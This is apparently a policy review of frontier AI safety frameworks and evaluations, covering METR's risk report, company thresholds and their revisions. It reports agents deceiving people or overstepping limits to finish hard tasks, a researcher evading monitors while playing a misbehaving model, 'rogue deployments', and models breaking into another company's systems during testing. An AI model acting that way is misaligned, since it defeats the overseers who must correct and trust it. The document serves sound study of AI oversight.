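In Shanghai AI Lab's tests of July 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the experts' 79 percent on the same test. Because it is an open-weight model, a small developer could by then download and build on a model that scored far above a 50 percent threshold. The threshold would still be safe, because a model below it would still know little about laboratory work, but it would no longer save much effort, since so many models would exceed it.

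Fixing this by raising the line as the frontier moves could make the template dangerous. If the best models scored 95 percent, a level of 70 would look suitably far behind them, but it would also clear a model almost as good as o1-preview. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" risk in its own biological assessment because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. In early 2024, METR could treat "behind the frontier" and "below the hazard" as roughly the same thing. A model can now be behind the frontier and still be hazardous, and only the hazard matters for safety.

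METR's August 2025 sample policy presumes that a model has reached the biological tier if it does about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had added safeguards as a precaution. Better evidence, such as a trial with people in a laboratory, could overturn the presumption. Together, the two templates would clear models well below those of early 2024, treat models like those of mid-2025 as dangerous, and require proper testing for anything in between. The comparison models don't have to change as newer models become more capable, though a developer may need new tests once the old ones become too easy.

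Magic, a company that builds coding models, sets a fixed threshold in its own policy. If a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic must plan full testing for dangerous abilities before much further development. METR's template lists a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8 percent for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions from spring 2024.

### What G42's advisers contributed

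Apart from Anthropic, which credited METR's parent organisation in 2023, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has most clearly acknowledged outside help with its policy. *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework* (Cabral, 2025) reported the framework's release on 6 February 2025.

On its website, G42 describes the framework as a collaboration with SaferAI and METR. Its press release more specifically credits the two with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". The company kept control of the decisions. A board of four of its executives, including its general counsel, oversees the framework, but G42 also promised yearly external reviews and a public transparency report.

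G42 does not identify which passages came from which adviser, but part of its testing procedure resembles METR's template closely enough to suggest, though not prove, a shared origin. G42 starts with easy-to-run public tests and moves to deeper ones only if these can't rule out a dangerous ability. If a G42 model scores lower than another company's model that is "definitively below" the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below the threshold. METR's template also allows a developer to argue from another model's results in this way.

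G42's rule avoids the problem of a fixed score because G42 can compare its models with newer ones as other companies test them. But the rule works only while someone publishes clear negative results. Once leading developers say they can't rule out a dangerous ability in their best models, as three had done in biology by August 2025, those models are no longer valid comparisons. G42 would then have to rely on older or weaker models, or do the deeper tests itself.

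METR later found all nine common elements in G42's policy when it compared companies' policies. This is weak evidence of the policy's quality because METR had helped write it. METR has said that it supports other companies with their policies but has not said which ones, so some may have had similar help that they do not publicize.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, covering February and March of that year. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their internal models. This access provided information about what was happening inside the companies that a policy text can't.

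METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would deliberately cause harm, considering the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Its central scenario is a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. A small one might be a few agents using the company's computers overnight for work that nobody had asked for. A large one could in principle keep itself going and resist being switched off.

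To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, the report used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of what their agents did. The agents were strongest where they could easily check their progress. In one test, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

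The evidence on motive came mainly from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it had tried to hide this. When tasks were difficult, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

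METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's evidence on loss of control consists almost entirely of such tests, because it had no access to other companies' incident records. Real incidents are better evidence of what agents do in ordinary work, but incident records include only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed and would miss an agent that was good at hiding its actions.

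The findings on opportunity were mixed. The companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a capable adversary could disable or deceive it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model managed to do this with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so a model attempting the same thing would have produced the equivalent of those notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or deceive the monitors.

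#### What METR concluded, and how firmly

METR judged that agents at these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It stated more definitely that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR said its broad access let it state the second conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

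The limit applies only when the company is actively investigating. Such an investigation begins when someone suspects a problem, and the conclusion doesn't guarantee that routine monitoring would raise that suspicion. The limit also depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. METR's evidence for this came from information about the models' design, their performance when they could not reason in writing, and the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. A new kind of model that did more of its reasoning internally would remove much of the support for the limit.

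METR also indicated that the finding might soon be out of date, as it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". The report was published seven weeks after the end of the period it covered.

### Who could edit or withhold the findings

METR gave each company a private report before releasing the public one. Each company then decided which pieces of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no control over the rest of the text, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore withhold some of the evidence for a conclusion from the public without changing the conclusion.

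The terms of METR's later work with Anthropic varied by project. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's reasoning using only its internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic could remove only non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

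The stricter terms led to no cuts and the looser ones to a great many, probably because the evaluators had different levels of access. A review based on one document contains few secrets, but a team that has seen how a company does its research can hardly explain its reasoning without revealing some. Better access makes an evaluator's judgement more reliable but also harder for others to check.

The cuts matter because the judgement was close and outsiders can't interpret the removed evidence for themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In the companion assessment, METR says that much of the removed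 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised this concern in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can give a short verdict because accountants largely agree on how to reach one. Without such agreement, a verdict on loss of control is only as useful as the evidence published with it.

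Outside review can affect what a company tells the public. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

### Why METR prefers to assess a company periodically

Most developer policies tie their main tests to a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before sale works well for those products because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can do harm before its release, since someone can steal it and the developer's own staff may already be relying on it for sensitive work.

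Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 February, immediately puts a thousand agents based on it to work on the company's code, tests the model in June, and releases it on 1 July. The release tests would come more than four months after the agents started, whereas an assessment at the end of March would have come after two. If the company kept the model for internal use only, there would be no release tests.

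The danger also depends on how closely a company monitors its agents and what it permits them to do, which testing the model alone cannot show. METR therefore planned from late 2025 to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into an industry-wide assessment. After the first Frontier Risk Report, METR called this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its release.

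An incident two months later supported the case for assessing models before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still testing their safety. A rule that applies only at release would have come too late, because the danger arose during testing. Axios also reported that evaluators were short of time and computing power. Periodic assessment could ease the time pressure, because its schedule would not depend on a launch date.

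California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries give officials some information about models that nobody outside the company can use, but the developers do the assessments themselves.

If periodic assessments are three months apart, a company can start using a new model the day after one ends, and nobody outside the company will examine it until the next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes to close this gap by keeping evaluators inside the company continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems.

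Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to METR's *Updates*, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks that autumn testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

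Closer access to AI companies makes an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers would have much more reason to target a team that could see what employees see at several rival companies. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may also find it harder to stay independent. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on any one company's goodwill, though it still needs a company's permission to work there.

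Tests at release remain useful for assessing misuse risk, because release is when most potential attackers first get access to a model. METR still does these tests, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both in partnership with the developer. For loss of control, the document proposes that each company work with METR to answer three questions about its internal use of AI: whether training might be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors.

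## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set and revise their own thresholds

METR can judge how close a company's models are to a threshold, but the company sets the threshold and can revise it. Since 2023, Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, Google DeepMind three times and OpenAI once. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current, and the newest version on Google DeepMind's list is 3.1.

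| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Date | 8 July 2026 | 15 April 2025 | 17 April 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
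| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Of the three developers, only Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although a Claude model came first in Shanghai AI Lab's 2026 hacking tests. The company addresses risks outside its four thresholds in other documents, such as its usage policy.

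### Anthropic's four thresholds

For each threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lists the steps it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It also gives a stricter standard that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone.

| A model reaches the threshold if it can | Anthropic's own plan | Standard for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
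| Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its "ASL-3" protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
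| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, propensities and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor all critical development work, and start ambitious security projects | A strong argument covering states, company insiders and the models themselves |

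ASL-3 is a set of protections, including filters for dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the model weights. The research organisation RAND grades the security of weights from one to five, with five the highest.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for a "strong argument" instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to eventually judge the arguments.

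For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

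### OpenAI's five criteria and two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only dangers that meet five criteria, which The Decoder summarises as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI's definitions are roughly these:

- plausible: someone can trace a path from the ability to the harm
- measurable: tests can track the ability closely
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars
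- novel: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021
- irreversible: the harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it afterwards

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, saying it did not fit the criteria. The trial version of the framework, from December 2023, had included it, with a top level for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the removal in its headline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused the company. Mowshowitz also put OpenAI's argument to its o3 model, whose response recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research.

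The fifth criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since people can change their minds back. But a campaign that swung a close election might be as hard to undo as a cyberattack. Under the second criterion, a danger can drop off the list when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a separate group of research categories, for which it develops threat models and tests.

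Each remaining danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without people. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

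One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and much better on misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought it committed OpenAI to little, because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

#### The Astra decision

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its leaders had reached this conclusion the night before, based on early test results and experts' views. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

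A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. These changes came before release, when tests tied to a launch date would have changed nothing. But the pause covered only some activities, and each could presumably resume once it met the new controls.

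The definition also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. If a model could break into 3 of 20 well-defended systems, OpenAI would have to decide whether 3 was "many". The meaning of "many" matters less under a "cannot rule out" standard, which is more cautious than "has reached", because OpenAI does not have to wait for a clear answer.

### Google DeepMind's earlier warnings

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra mitigations. The first version of its framework, summarised in Google DeepMind (2024), had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals.

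Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. The two companies had much the same evidence, so the difference probably comes from their rules for what belongs in a framework.

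In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to help that adds expected harm "at severe scale". This makes it partly a risk threshold, so tests alone cannot show whether a model has reached it. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, Google reviews a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. For automated AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large internal deployments.

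Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which a model reaches before the critical levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, they trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once the risk becomes significant. They serve much the same purpose as the Shanghai framework's yellow lines.

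The new version also raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had loosened its own requirement for protection against insiders.

### What became of the promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

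In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in version 3.0. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and its competitors' models together add 4 in 1,000. If Anthropic paused, the total would initially fall from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. The pause would make the world less safe only if the competitors' risk then rose by more than a quarter, for example because they gained Anthropic's customers or lacked the safety methods it would have developed. That could happen, but whether it would is an empirical question, and the company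 arguing that it would has a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic still makes two firm commitments to delay, both only for "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

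Neither commitment covers the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic said in April that it could still pause in other circumstances, and in the current version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to that as they could have held it to the old rule.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that its basic design principle was flexibility. One advantage for readers is that Anthropic can now admit in a risk report that the risk is high, whereas the old policy gave it a reason to interpret its own standard generously if it could not meet it. Anthropic has promised to admit when the risk is high, even if its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

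*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar exception in OpenAI's policy, which lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under the simpler rules of the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" risk after mitigation, and it would stop developing one that scored "critical".

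Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called the company's actions voluntary and unilateral. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A halt to general release is compatible with that view, because the company can still train models and use them internally. However, such a halt would do little about the risks that METR found inside companies.

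### Eight revisions of one policy

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of its changes, in the policy itself and in a dated log, Anthropic (2026).

| Version | Added or reworded | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards | Ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; time between full tests extended from three months to six |
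| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research | Promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection of the weights from sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports; public safety goals | Unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models |
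| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; reminder that Anthropic may still pause | – |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel weapons threshold | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction; narrower threshold for AI research | Access to fully unredacted reports for all cleared staff (now at least 200 employees) |

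With version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to show, as required, that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale.

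None of these was serious, but Anthropic dealt with three of the four by changing the policy. It lengthened the testing interval, clarified the rule about tasks and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. It had sensible reasons, since teams had been rushing to test often instead of testing well, and nobody could predict that margin with confidence. Even so, a rule has limited force if the company changes it whenever it is hard to follow.

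The timing of version 2.2 raises the same concern. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that a biological attack was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also published goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are "not hard commitments", but the company publicly grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it missed the target. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals and had replaced one of those, launching ambitious security projects, with more detailed goals.

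### The biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ in who gets a model's help and what they could make with it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

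The lower threshold concerns existing kinds of weapons and people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic can treat a model as having reached it without showing that it has, which would take evidence of uplift. A false alarm does fairly little harm, since Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are already running. Wrongly treating a model as below the threshold could leave a dangerous model without them.

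The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, trying to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, without such a specialist. The fixed baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

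Suppose the team can handle production and spreading but needs a specialist to design the agent and check that it works. A model that could do both jobs would cross the threshold, but one that could only do the design would not, because the team would still have to find a specialist. This is a clearer test than whether a model helps "significantly", but it can miss a large partial gain. If the design-only model cut the specialist's job from two years to two weeks, the team might find a specialist much more easily, for instance by disguising the purpose of the work.

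Anthropic has changed the threshold considerably in little more than a year. The March 2025 version referred to substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be better, but readers cannot directly compare a judgement that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold with judgements about models from before May.

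The November decision mattered less for Anthropic than the threshold's description suggests. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, the company's plan would have called for ASL-3-level protections across more uses and for recommendations to policymakers, but it would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model. Only the standard for the whole industry includes security near RAND's level 4.

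In a November post titled *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That is a bigger problem for the higher threshold, because Anthropic can apply the lower threshold's protections early as a precaution but adds the higher one's extra measures only after judging that a model has crossed it.

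Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already covered the revised biology threshold. It also raised its risk rating for one threat model from "very low" to "low". The policy does not require Anthropic to give probabilities for these ratings, so outsiders can see the direction of the change more easily than its size.

The report's section on misaligned models is an example of a "strong argument". Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that monitoring would probably stop much of the harm if they were misaligned. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may reveal errors but can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

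### An AI research threshold reached by forecast

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of AI, but they measure it differently.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice the normal pace |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
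| Google DeepMind | A model could replace any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold would apply but OpenAI's measure of speed would not.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as achieving in one year what would otherwise have taken two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would then mean a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

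Anthropic narrowed this threshold on 8 July 2026. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to normal, Anthropic no longer counts this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace is steady and it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but the change took effect a week before the date of the models that METR then assessed against the threshold.

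Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. METR called a crossing plausible, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not reached the threshold.

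Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

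The day before the last of these, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

Acting on a forecast is right here because an acceleration shows up in the data only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, and forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company first disclosed one of its most important safety decisions in a document for investors.

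Crossing this threshold triggers the monitoring and security work in Anthropic's plan. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model above the threshold if redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. Crossing the threshold triggers a pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors also applies.

### What companies now have to publish and review

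Until 2025 a company could have withdrawn its policy without breaking any law. All three companies have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which they use to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, review it at least once a year, and record how and why they change it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. Under the Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

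California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, review them every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

These duties do not necessarily apply to the policies described above. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose on 28 May, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A company can therefore make modest commitments in its legally binding document and more ambitious ones in a document it is freer to change, in which case California's requirement to follow a published framework would mainly protect the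 modest commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

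Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and by limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Under such a law, the company that wrote the threshold would no longer decide alone when to stop.

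## Institute frameworks and developer policies compared

A law that makes a company follow its own policy can achieve only as much as the policy promises. In December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), and the best policy got 34 percent.

### SaferAI's grades for twelve company policies

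The criteria come from SaferAI's own framework and follow its four components, each worth a quarter of the total. A policy gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 if it covers the subject in little detail, and 100 if it leaves almost no room for improvement. Firmer wording scores higher, so a promise to pause gets a better score than a promise to consider pausing. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others checked them, and the study gives reasons for all 780.

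| Policy | Governance (%) | Treatment (%) | Analysis and evaluation (%) | Risk identification (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Median of all twelve | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 | 54 |

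The other seven policies scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 18 percent (Microsoft and Amazon). The last row combines the highest score any company got on each criterion, so a company that copied the best passages from its competitors would reach 54 percent, three times the median.

The ranking depends heavily on the governance scores. Without them, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 percent to 29 percent, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

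All twelve policies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Most used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. SaferAI's preference for numbers doesn't fully explain the low scores, because one of its criteria accepts a limit stated in words, such as a scenario the company will not allow.

The scores for finding unknown risks were even lower, between 0 and 10 percent. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list. A company could follow such a policy fully while a risk outside the list developed.

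Stelling and colleagues also found little independent oversight. Seven policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards they would use. They conclude that overall, the policies work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

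### What the grades can't show

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies, not whether the companies followed them. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had promised in its policy to share test results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one so high that no dangerous model would reach it.

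The larger difficulty is that SaferAI wrote the criteria used to score companies. A company that adopted SaferAI's framework in full would score close to 100 percent by design, while one that used thresholds like Berkeley's, which don't require a probability of harm, would lose marks for a defensible choice. Stelling and colleagues can reply that the practices come from industries with decades of experience, and that an earlier survey found broad expert support for many of them. They also note that their criteria resemble parts of the European code of practice, but this is weaker support because SaferAI helped draft the code.

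The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 with its policy. G42 ranks third because of its governance score, and governance is one of the two subjects on which the company credited SaferAI and METR with help. The score may simply reflect good advice, but SaferAI can't establish that by grading its own client, so another grader should check it.

These objections weaken some findings more than others. The 34 percent figure depends on SaferAI's criteria and weights, and it applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. But anyone can check in the twelve texts that none describes a process for finding new kinds of risk.

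### The Safety Index of July 2026

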